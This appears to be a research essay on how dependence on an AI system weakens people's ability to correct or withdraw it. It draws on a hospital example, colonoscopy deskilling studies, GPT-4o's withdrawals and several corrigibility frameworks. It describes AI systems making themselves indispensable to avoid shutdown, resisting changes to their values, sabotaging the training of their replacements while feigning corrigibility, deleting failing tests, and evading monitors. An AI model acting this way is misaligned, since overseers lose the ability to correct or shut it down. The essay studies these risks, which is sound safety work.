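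In practice the board would seldom know h exactly. Suppose a nurse reports a pattern that is either a fault that would do 90 units of harm or a harmless coincidence. If withdrawing the system would do 10 units of harm, the board should withdraw it once it thinks the chance of a fault is above 11%. If withdrawal would do 80 units of harm, the board should wait until the chance is above 89%. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can shut a system down on warning signs, before they understand the problem. This precaution makes sense only where a needless shutdown does little harm.

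The calculation also assumes that whoever decides counts all the harm. If the board gives harm to patients only half its proper weight, and patients bear all of h, it keeps the system running whenever h is below 2W. The board then leaves 20% of flawed systems running if it has the schedulers, and all of them if it doesn't. Dependence therefore worsens the previous section's problem of an owner with little reason to care about patients.

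### Whether misalignment is the real problem

Someone who holds the divergence view could reply that all of this is a worry about misalignment. Every loss in the calculation is multiplied by p, so the sensible response is to build better systems and test them harder. On this view, dependence can make the harm worse but doesn't cause it.

The comparison is good, but it also supports the correction view. Distance from a hospital affects who survives a heart attack, even though it doesn't cause heart attacks. Likewise, in the calculation, p is 5% for both networks and only the severity differs. The average loss from a misaligned system is 9.5 for the network with schedulers and 48 for the network without them, about five times as much.

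Alignment and alternatives are therefore two ways of reducing the same expected loss. To bring the dependent network's expected loss down to its neighbour's, the developer would have to cut p from 5% to about 1%. If that takes little effort, it may be the better option, because it also helps with flaws that nobody detects. If the board again detects half of the flaws, cutting p to 1% reduces the dependent network's expected loss from 2.45 to 0.49, whereas rehiring the schedulers reduces it only to about 1.49. The reply is a good one from a developer who can make such a cut. A hospital board cannot retrain the vendor's system, but it can decide whether to employ schedulers.

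Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control also makes it hard to separate the two worries. They use the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and that cost includes what people lose by withdrawing the system.

Dependence might also raise p over time. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which shocks occasionally disable AI systems and people can restore them. Alignment persists only if the systems continue to depend on people for restoration and people continue to direct their help to the aligned ones. Where shocks are rare relative to the disadvantage that alignment imposes on a system, people have to pick the aligned systems almost every time. The model is abstract, but it suggests a problem for customers who have no alternative. A hospital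 that needs its triage system back by the evening will restore the one it has, even if that system is misaligned.

### Rebuilding alternatives when they are needed

A more practical reply is that the network can hire schedulers again if it ever needs them, rather than pay people for years to stand by for a fault that will probably never happen. Davidson's expectation that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear applies the same reasoning on a larger scale.

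The reply works if the network can get a working alternative in the time between a warning it acts on and the moment the system must stop. If rebuilding takes 120 days and the warning comes 150 days ahead, the reply succeeds, and permanent schedulers would have been a waste of money. If the warning comes only 30 days ahead, the network spends 90 days without a working alternative. At the earlier example's rate of two patients harmed a day, 180 patients would be harmed.

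The warning time depends on the source of the flaw. When the board's own priorities change, it can usually take as long as it likes, because the system is no worse than before. The sale of a vendor might take months. A bad update can arrive overnight, but the network may be able to restore the earlier version within hours if the vendor has kept it. If the flaw was there from the start, the earlier version has it too, and the warning may be the discovery that patients are already being harmed. An epidemic could be nearly as sudden, and it would come when the hospital was least able to retrain anybody. The reply therefore works well for changed values and many changes of owner, but poorly for mistaken assessments and sudden changes of circumstance.

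Rebuilding may also take longer than the network expects. If twenty hospital networks use the same system and it has a fault, all twenty will be looking for schedulers in the same week. The people who could train new ones may have retired. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a backup protects people only if it doesn't share the failure it is meant to cover. A second scheduling product built on the same underlying AI model might have to stop on the same day as the first.

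Warnings can also become less reliable. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a population of AI systems in which some variants are misaligned and other AI systems monitor them. If the monitors come from the same population, they catch fewer misaligned variants as those variants spread, and past a tipping point the misaligned variants take over. The paper also argues that people are most likely to succeed in binding an AI to an arrangement while they still have leverage over it. Similarly, a hospital would do better to negotiate its right to leave before it dismisses its schedulers.

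People can also lose the system without anyone choosing to withdraw it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down, as a safeguard, and keeping it where it should be unable to do so. In one scenario, the AI fails for so long that people come to depend on its help, and then it succeeds. The people affected bear W, which is 10 for one hospital network and 80 for the other, without getting to compare it with h. The paper suggests that this might be less harmful if shutting down necessarily took the AI a long time, which would give people warning.

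### When to wait before giving up an alternative

The board can also keep the schedulers for now, watch how the system performs, and decide later. Economists have studied such choices since two 1974 papers on environmental decisions, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. A government that leaves a forest standing this year can still clear it next year, but it cannot get a cleared forest back if the forest later turns out to be valuable. The gain in expected value from being able to wait and learn before deciding is called option value, or quasi-option value. According to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), Arrow and Fisher accepted that the idea could apply outside environmental economics.

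Suppose the schedulers' salaries come to 1 in the first year and 3 over the rest of the system's life, and that the first year will reveal whether the system is flawed. If it is, the board keeps them for the remaining years. If it isn't, the board lets them go. With the other numbers as before, the expected costs are:

| Plan | Salaries | Loss from flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the schedulers now | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
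| Keep them for good | 4 | 0.475 | 4.475 |
| Keep them for a year, then decide | 1.15 | 0.475 | 1.625 |

A board that compared only the first two plans would dismiss the schedulers. The third plan beats both, and its advantage of 0.775 over the better of them is the option value. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that option value doesn't depend on aversion to risk, so this holds even if the board isn't unusually cautious. Option value is also never negative, because someone who learns more before choosing can always make the choice they would have made anyway. Waiting can still cost more than it is worth, since the salaries have to be paid.

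Waiting makes sense only if the board learns something from it. OECD's *Quasi-option value* states that there is nothing to gain by delay if the ignorance cannot be resolved. For the hospital, the third plan would cost 3.4 if the year revealed no flaws, which is worse than dismissing the schedulers at once. It beats immediate dismissal only if the year would reveal more than about 56% of flaws. A board that keeps its schedulers for a year should therefore use the time to look for faults, for instance by having them draw up some lists independently and comparing the results.

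The source of the information matters too. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If people could learn about an AI system only by coming to depend on it, waiting would teach them nothing. But usually they can learn by using it while keeping their alternatives. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, makes a similar case for pilots, which cost something but let a company learn about a system before committing to it. The neighbouring hospital network is in effect running a long pilot, since it uses the system every day and keeps up its schedulers' skills.

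The schedulers' departure may not closely resemble clearing a forest, because the network could eventually train new ones. The quicker and cheaper that is, the less the board gains by waiting. Option value may also matter much less than more ordinary considerations. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than properly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. For the hospital, the equivalent may be working out what its schedulers cost and how many patients a four-month gap would harm.

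Waiting offers least protection against a system that behaves well until people can no longer replace it. A trial that keeps the schedulers on staff would not expose this flaw, because the system behaves well while they can still take over. The board would have to keep them permanently or accept the risk, and with a 5% chance of misalignment and salaries of 4, accepting the risk is the better option on this calculation.

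## Evidence on whether people who rely on AI can still check it and do without it

The calculations for the hospital network mostly assumed that somebody notices a fault, that the board is willing to act on it, and that whoever takes over can do the work, but any of these can fail. If the staff notice 80% of serious faults, the board acts on 80% of those, and the replacement copes 80% of the time, the network corrects only about half of its serious faults (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). The failures may also occur together, since people who no longer draw up theatre lists are probably slower to spot a bad list and worse at replacing it.

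### Noticing a fault

Laws and company policies on AI often call for a human to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this job wears down the people who do it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared for the rare emergencies when they have to step in.

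The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that supervising an AI agent is hard even for someone new to the job, because the agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them and asks for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. The second is that people get worse at supervising the longer they use AI.

Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite supports only the claim about difficulty. In one study, experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, which is risky because agents sometimes delete the tests they fail. But the study doesn't show that these programmers used to check more carefully. Brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot showed reduced connectivity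 while they used it, but that doesn't mean they would write worse without it. Some of the other evidence is blog posts and a Reddit thread.

The best evidence that people get worse at working without AI after relying on it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the centres used it only on randomly chosen days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the software was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies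 and had an average of 28 years' experience.

Before they began using the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. If the software caused the whole drop, about 60 more patients with adenomas would go undiagnosed for every 1,000 these doctors examined without AI.

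It is much less clear whether the software caused this, because the study had no comparison group of centres that never used AI. The number of examinations also rose, from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this extra workload might explain the result.

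The drop was also uneven. Among the five female doctors, the detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the fourteen men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, slightly less than their rate without it a few months earlier, though this difference could also be chance. Yet in an analysis of 20 randomised trials, such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the software helps that much and nothing else had changed, detection with it should have been higher than the old rate. One explanation is that something like workload lowered detection both with and without the software. Another,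 suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, is that the trials exaggerated the software's benefit because using it had made doctors worse on the days without it.

Three months also seems a short time in which to forget a skill after 28 years, especially as doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in that period without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. A lapse of attention would matter for anyone checking an AI system, but it might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

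*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examined how doctors perform after AI is taken away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

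| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while the software was on. Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Of the six experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse.

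This is good news for anyone who may have to withdraw a system, but it doesn't rule out a modest loss. The results for the experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The less experienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice between the first phase and the last, which should have made them better, so there might have been some harm even though their rate didn't change. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase.

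Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. The Polish result is more relevant to people checking a system that is still running, and the Norwegian result to people who have to manage without it.

A third study found no decline even while AI was still in use. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, followed 53 doctors at one centre for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving on examinations without AI, and the others showed no significant change. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026,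 found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one.

There is some reason to worry about skill loss, but it is weaker than Mitchell and colleagues suggest. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines, and reply that a search engine's user judges a page the engine has found, while an agent's supervisor has to approve actions in a plan already under way. The colonoscopy studies can't show whether people will adapt to supervising agents, because finding polyps is a narrow visual task that doctors still do themselves, and supervising an agent may be much harder.

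None of these studies measured how often people catch an AI system's mistakes. An organisation could measure this by planting errors, one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. The hospital network could put 20 wrong drug orders into its queue, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients. If the staff caught 12, the board could use an estimate of 60% in its calculations instead of a guess. The estimate would probably be too high for unfamiliar faults, since the board can plant only errors it has already thought of. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge employees' performance.

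They recommend that staff also regularly do the work without AI, as schedulers at the neighbouring hospital network already do. This is somewhat less efficient, but it maintains the knowledge staff need both to spot a bad list and to write a good one.

### Being willing to act

People who could notice a fault in an AI system may not want to hear about it, or may prefer the faulty system. The largest body of evidence on this comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The study used software to sort and summarise the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them.

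The study rated each conversation for its potential to disempower the user in any of three ways: the user might come to believe something false, hand a moral judgment over to the AI, or let it make decisions or take actions that should express the user's own values. It also rated conditions that could make such harm more likely, including emotional vulnerability, treating the AI as an authority, and reliance or dependency.

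Severe cases were rare. The most common severe form of disempowerment potential, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about one in 300. At these rates, a service that handled 100 million conversations a day could still have up to 100,000 severe cases of distorted beliefs daily. Among conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The study didn't establish why. One possibility is that a different mix of people began giving feedback.

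Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general, which is the most worrying finding for anyone who hopes that customers will complain when a system goes wrong. In one pattern, people had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a single conversation, and came straight back for the next one. Some people who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", so they noticed that something was wrong only after they had acted.

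Chat logs can't show how dependent these people were. The researchers looked at one conversation at a time, so they could detect heavy reliance, but they would learn of other sources of help only if users mentioned them. The logs rarely show what people did afterwards, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also can't show whether users would stop using Claude if they learned it had a serious fault.

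Companies can also misread their users' approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the usual model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. It believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check.

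OpenAI had only weak warning signs before it released the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It chose to trust the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

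The episode resembles a feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Tired or inattentive people approve whatever looks confident and pleasant, developers treat the approval as a sign of success, and training then produces more of the same. This could happen with OpenAI's users even if they were alert and in practice, because they only had to like being flattered.

### Managing afterwards

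OpenAI finished releasing the April update on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see from early use and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

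This withdrawal was about as easy as possible. The previous version was available and familiar to users, and the update had been out for only a few days, so people had had little time to build their work or habits around it. The burden of withdrawal, W in the hospital calculation, was therefore close to zero.

Withdrawing GPT-4o itself was harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that losing GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in OpenAI's question-and-answer session on Reddit. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring it back. In a post quoted by Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models seemed stronger than their attachment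 to earlier technology. He called it a mistake to have suddenly removed models "that users depended on in their workflows".

These users had a replacement from the first day, but some of them did not find it good enough. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying customers had wanted more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. GPT-5 might have been a good alternative for someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet, but it was a poor one for someone who wanted a familiar, friendly voice, and a test of capabilities would not have revealed this difference.

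Users' complaints led OpenAI to reverse its withdrawal of GPT-4o within days. OpenAI was not removing the model because of a dangerous fault, so the reversal doesn't show that users could force a company to keep a dangerous model. But a company that withdrew a model because of an uncertain warning might face the same complaints, and it would have little proof to offer in reply.

GPT-4o's final removal suggests that a company can make a model easier to withdraw if it waits and improves the alternatives first. OpenAI gave its newer models a warmer personality and more settings for tone, and by January 2026 only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. On 29 January, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT in about two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that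 a small group begged Altman to keep it, and that the host of a live podcast with him mentioned thousands of messages about it. This time OpenAI went ahead, and its *Model Release Notes* record the retirement on 13 February. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, so the withdrawal was only partial.

A six-month delay was acceptable because the purpose was to retire an old product. If GPT-4o had been harming people, waiting six months for them to get used to something else would have prolonged the harm.

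In all these withdrawals, the company could offer its users another version of the same product. Nobody has yet observed a society that wanted to withdraw an AI system and could not. The hospital network's four months without schedulers are hypothetical, and neither the colonoscopy studies nor the GPT-4o episodes show how a real case would turn out. The Norwegian clinics are the closest real example, but their software only helped doctors with examinations they were still doing themselves. Without it, the doctors still had a camera and plenty of recent practice. If the hospital network turned off its scheduling system, it would have nobody who had drawn up a theatre list for years.

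Even losing a skill completely may not matter if something else can do the job. *Who's in Charge?* does not count people as disempowered when they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. If GPS failed, a ship might be able to use another satellite system, unless jamming blocked both.

The hospital network could similarly buy a second scheduling system instead of retraining people. This would help it manage if the first system were withdrawn, and the board might notice some faults by comparing the two systems' lists. But where the lists disagreed, somebody would still have to know enough about scheduling to tell which was wrong.

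## Whether corrigibility requires people to keep viable alternatives

If the hospital network lets its schedulers go, its board may never order the AI system to stop, because nobody could take over. That could happen even if the system would obey the order, never misleads anyone and helps with its own repair. Buying such a system may therefore not remove the need to pay schedulers to stay in practice. Whether the system counts as corrigible depends on which definition is used.

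### Requirements on the agent

Soares and colleagues give four requirements for a corrigible agent:

- It must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. The hospital's system meets this requirement if it stops when told to, however many operations the hospital then has to cancel.
- It must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers, so it may not exaggerate how many patients would suffer if it stopped. In the dependent network, though, the true number might be enough to put the board off.
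- It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the breakage. A trained scheduler is arguably a safety measure too. But a button is a means of stopping the system, while a scheduler makes it bearable to stop.
- It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

The requirement to preserve people's ability to correct the system comes closest to requiring that they keep viable alternatives, because in one ordinary sense people are unable to do something if it would harm them too much. But Soares and colleagues explain this requirement as a rule about successors, under which a corrigible agent may create new agents only if those are corrigible too.

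Their formal version also sets conditions only on the agent. In it, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent's goals must lead it to shut down if they press the button, and must give it no incentive to prevent or cause a press. It may build successors only if they also obey the button. Apart from these requirements, it should pursue its normal task. An agent could meet all of these conditions whether a hospital employs fifty human schedulers or none. Pursuing the normal task could even increase dependence, because the better the system schedules, the less reason the board has to pay anyone else to do it.

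Soares and colleagues recognise that shutting down can be harmful. They imagine an agent that is ordered to shut down halfway through constructing a building. If its heavy machinery stops at once, people nearby may get hurt, but if it has to dismantle what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. Similarly, the hospital's system might be told to shut down with drug orders half placed. It could finish or cancel those orders properly and still leave nobody to place tomorrow's.

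Utility indifference, one design that Soares and colleagues examine, could leave people particularly badly prepared for a shutdown. If the programmers press the shutdown button, the agent's score is raised to whatever it would have expected had they not pressed it, so it has nothing to gain by preventing a press. But Soares and colleagues prove that until the button is pressed, the agent acts as if nobody will ever press it, so it will not do its normal work even slightly worse to make a shutdown go better. If keeping an up-to-date handover file slowed the hospital's scheduling by a second a day, this agent would not keep one, even if shutting down without it would be a disaster.

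*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later variant, causal indifference, that avoids this problem. The agent prepares both for a shutdown order and for its absence, but ignores any influence its actions have on which happens. It would keep the handover file if its goals for shutdown included an orderly handover, though someone at the hospital would still have to be able to use the file.

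### Accounts that ask for more than obedience

Paul Christiano (2017), an alignment researcher, uses the word much more broadly in a post also titled *Corrigibility*. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps him find out whether he built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour, and acquire resources and "remain in effective control of them". By this standard, the dependent hospital has a problem even if the system obeys every order. The board has a working off switch and the authority to use it, but its control is hardly effective if shutting the system down would do too much harm.

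However, Christiano's way of meeting this standard may not protect the schedulers. He proposes agents that follow their overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to stay in control, so such an agent turns off because the overseer wants it off. If the board wants to save on salaries and has never thought about managing without the system, the agent could help it dismiss the schedulers without violating any of its preferences. The agent should probably warn the board first, since Christiano also lists avoiding unpleasant surprises. If the board went ahead anyway, it would have much less control than before, even though the AI had respected its wishes.

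*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose single overriding aim is to empower a designated principal, the person or group in charge, to guide, correct and control them. The principal's control extends to the consequences of a model's actions and to its design and goals. If the board lost the only people who can do the system's work, it would have less power to correct the system, so an AI with this aim would have a reason to help keep those people. Potham and Harms also want developers to test whether their models gradually disempower the principal.

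Yet they also require the agent to defer unconditionally. In one of their examples, the principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent donates the cans that are still good to a food bank. They count this as a failure, because the agent was pursuing something other than its principal's power to correct it. By the same reasoning, if the board told the hospital's system to delete the old scheduling manuals, the system should delete them, though it could first point out that this would be hard to undo. On this account, if shutting the system down would do too much harm for anyone to order it, the principal lacks power it ought to have, but the system may have done everything required of it.

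Carey and Everitt address the problem directly. They point out that an agent could obey every shutdown order and keep the human properly informed, yet still avoid shutdown "by making itself indispensable to the human". Their own version of corrigibility, called shutdown instructability, therefore has three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the human tells it to.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse.
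- Caution: on average, shutting the agent down leaves the human no worse off than some neutral level, which they set at zero.

The dependent hospital's system fails the caution condition. Even a perfectly vigilant board may never ask for a shutdown, because continuing with a faulty system is better than cancelling four months of operations. Carey and Everitt contrast their definition with an earlier idea, non-obstruction. An agent is non-obstructive if people do at least as well with it as they would by shutting it down, and would still do so if their values changed. An indispensable system can easily pass that test, because almost anything it does leaves people better off than shutting it down would.

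The caution condition has two weaknesses as a test of dependence. Because it is an average, a system could pass if shutdown left people 1 unit better off on 99 days out of 100 and 50 units worse off on the remaining day, perhaps during an epidemic. The result also depends on the neutral level. If the board sets that level at how the hospital ran before it bought the system, stopping the system with no schedulers falls far below it. If the board sets it at how a hospital with neither schedulers nor software would run, any shutdown that leaves the hospital in that state passes. The board should therefore choose the baseline before it dismisses anybody.

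Carey and Everitt also describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of an agent and a particular human. The same scheduling software could therefore be shutdown instructable at the neighbouring network, where trained people can take over, but not at the network that depends on it.

### The off-switch game with a withdrawal cost

Dependence might also affect whether an AI has a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model such a choice with a robot and a human. The robot can take an action but doesn't know the action's value to the human, u. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human, and switching it off has a value of zero.

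If the human knows u, the action's value to them, and chooses sensibly, the robot never does worse by waiting, because the human allows the action when u is positive and switches the robot off when u is negative. The robot's incentive to wait is how much better waiting turns out on average than its next best option. This incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants and disappears if the robot is certain.

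Suppose u is equally likely to be any value from −10 to 10. Acting at once then yields 0 on average. Waiting yields an average of 2.5, because half the time the human allows an action worth 5 on average, and otherwise the result is 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't include a withdrawal cost, but it is easy to add one. Let switching the robot off cost the human W, on the same scale as u. The human now does it only if u is below −W, since a milder harm is cheaper to put up with. The average result of waiting becomes

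average of the larger of u and −W = (10 − W)²/40, for W between 0 and 10.

People also make mistakes, so the table below includes how often the human can choose wrongly before the robot does better by acting without asking. This figure assumes that mistakes are equally likely whatever the stakes.

| Withdrawal cost W | Average result of waiting, if the human makes no mistakes | Harmful actions the human stops | Mistakes at which asking stops being worthwhile |
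|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.625 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Dependence weakens both the human's oversight and the robot's incentive to ask for approval. At a withdrawal penalty of 5, the human lets half of all harmful actions through, and the robot gains only a quarter as much by asking as it would with no penalty. At a penalty of 10, the human would approve anything, so the robot gains nothing by asking.

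The robot's reason to defer also becomes much more sensitive to human error, because a mistaken shutdown now loses 5 as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model people as erring mostly when little is at stake, which would make the limit less strict. They also give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. If schedulers who are out of practice make more mistakes, an AI that reasoned like this robot would also have less reason to defer to them.

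Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off at zero "without loss of generality". This is mathematically correct, because only the differences between outcomes matter. Adding a withdrawal cost W to switching off has the same effect as raising the action's average value by W, and they found that the incentive to defer falls as this value rises further above zero. In their game, a high value means that the robot has good reason to expect its action to help. A high withdrawal cost produces the same value by making switching off worse, without making the action any better.

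An AI can also be built to defer for a different reason. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes an AI with five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task well. Nothing it could gain on the task outweighs waiting for approval, so a rise in W would not make it stop asking. But the human would still approve half of its harmful actions at a cost of 5. The off-switch goal would not prevent this, because it only keeps the switch working and does not ensure that people can bear the consequences of pressing it.

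### Four kinds of correction

In the off-switch game, the human can only accept the action or lose the whole robot. A hospital board can often refuse a new way of ranking patients and keep the rest of the system running, which loses far less than W. How much the hospital's dependence on the system matters is therefore determined by the kind of correction a flaw requires.

**Repair in service** means changing the system while it keeps working. A hospital board that uses the system to schedule operations doesn't need another way to schedule them during the repair, as long as patients can tolerate the fault until it is fixed. But the board needs someone who can tell whether the repair has worked.

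**Returning to an earlier version** requires a saved copy that still works with the hospital's current records and doesn't have the flaw. OpenAI was able to restore the previous GPT-4o in about a day because it met all these conditions.

**Switching to a substitute system** lets the hospital keep scheduling operations by software, but it requires another product that is good enough, can be connected quickly and doesn't share the flaw.

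**Doing without** any such system requires people who can do the work, or work that can wait.

The table gives invented costs for the cheapest correction that would fix each flaw. They are in millions of dollars, as in the earlier hospital calculations.

| Cheapest correction that works | Share of flaws | Cost without schedulers | Cost with schedulers on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair in service | 50% | 2 | 2 |
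| Earlier version | 25% | 5 | 5 |
| Substitute system | 15% | 40 | 10 |
| Doing without | 10% | 80 | 10 |

If the harm from leaving a flaw alone again ranges evenly from 0 to 100 and the board takes whichever course causes the smaller loss, the average loss from a flawed system is about 11.8 without schedulers and 4.6 with them. The dependent network could fix three-quarters of its flaws with little loss, but about four-fifths of its losses would come from flaws that require using a substitute or doing without the system. A backup might therefore be worth buying even if customers rarely need it.

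The fallback the hospital needs depends on what is wrong with its AI system. If the board's priorities change, the hospital only needs to repair the system while it stays in use. If an update is bad, it only needs to restore the previous version. But if a triage flaw that has been there from the start is hurting patients, and nobody yet knows how to repair it, the hospital needs a system built differently or people who can triage without AI.

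It also matters who a system is corrigible to. Soares and colleagues' requirements are about obedience to programmers, so if a drug distributor bought the vendor, the system would accept changes that favoured the distributor's products. The distributor would also control any repair or return to an earlier version. To avoid those changes, the hospital would need a substitute from another supplier or its own staff to do the work.

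### Telling the system to train its replacements

A defender of corrigible AI could reply that the hospital board doesn't need to keep alternatives ready, because it can order the system to create them. The system has a record of every theatre list it has drawn up and what happened to the patients. It could use those cases to train new schedulers, hand over one ward at a time while checking their lists, and stop once they were running every ward. Withdrawing the system would be very disruptive on the first day of the handover, but the disruption would shrink to almost nothing by the end.

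The strongest argument against keeping alternatives on standby is that the AI system can use the skill that made people dependent on it to make them independent again. This costs nothing until somebody wants to leave. If the board wants to leave because of the price, or because it prefers human schedulers, a slow handover harms nobody and is better than paying people to stand by for years.

A handover is much less attractive if the system is already hurting people. Even if the system taught so well that it cut the time needed to replace the schedulers from 120 days to 40, the fault in the earlier example would still harm 80 patients, twenty times as many as at the network with schedulers on call.

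#### When the flaw is in the corrigibility itself

The argument also assumes that the system is still corrigible when it receives the order. A system that only appeared corrigible could train the new schedulers badly or keep reporting that they weren't ready. The board would struggle to detect this because it would have nobody left who knew the work.

In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, Alexander describes the same weakness in plans to align AI by finding its mistakes and training them away. He argues that developers can test a model in a million strange situations and correct each failure, but only if the model isn't working against them. A model protecting its existing goals may hide its failures or behave as though training had removed them. Alexander was writing after an experiment in which one of Anthropic's Claude models resisted attempts to change its values, so he did not consider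 this merely hypothetical.

Christiano gives a reason for more optimism. He argues that a nearly corrigible AI may help to repair itself. An ordinary agent with a slightly wrong goal would build successors that share that goal. But a corrigible agent with a slightly wrong picture of its overseer's preferences would still prefer successors that share the overseer's actual preferences, because it knows that the overseer would want the picture to improve. Small errors would then shrink from one generation to the next. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, since a stumble there does little harm.

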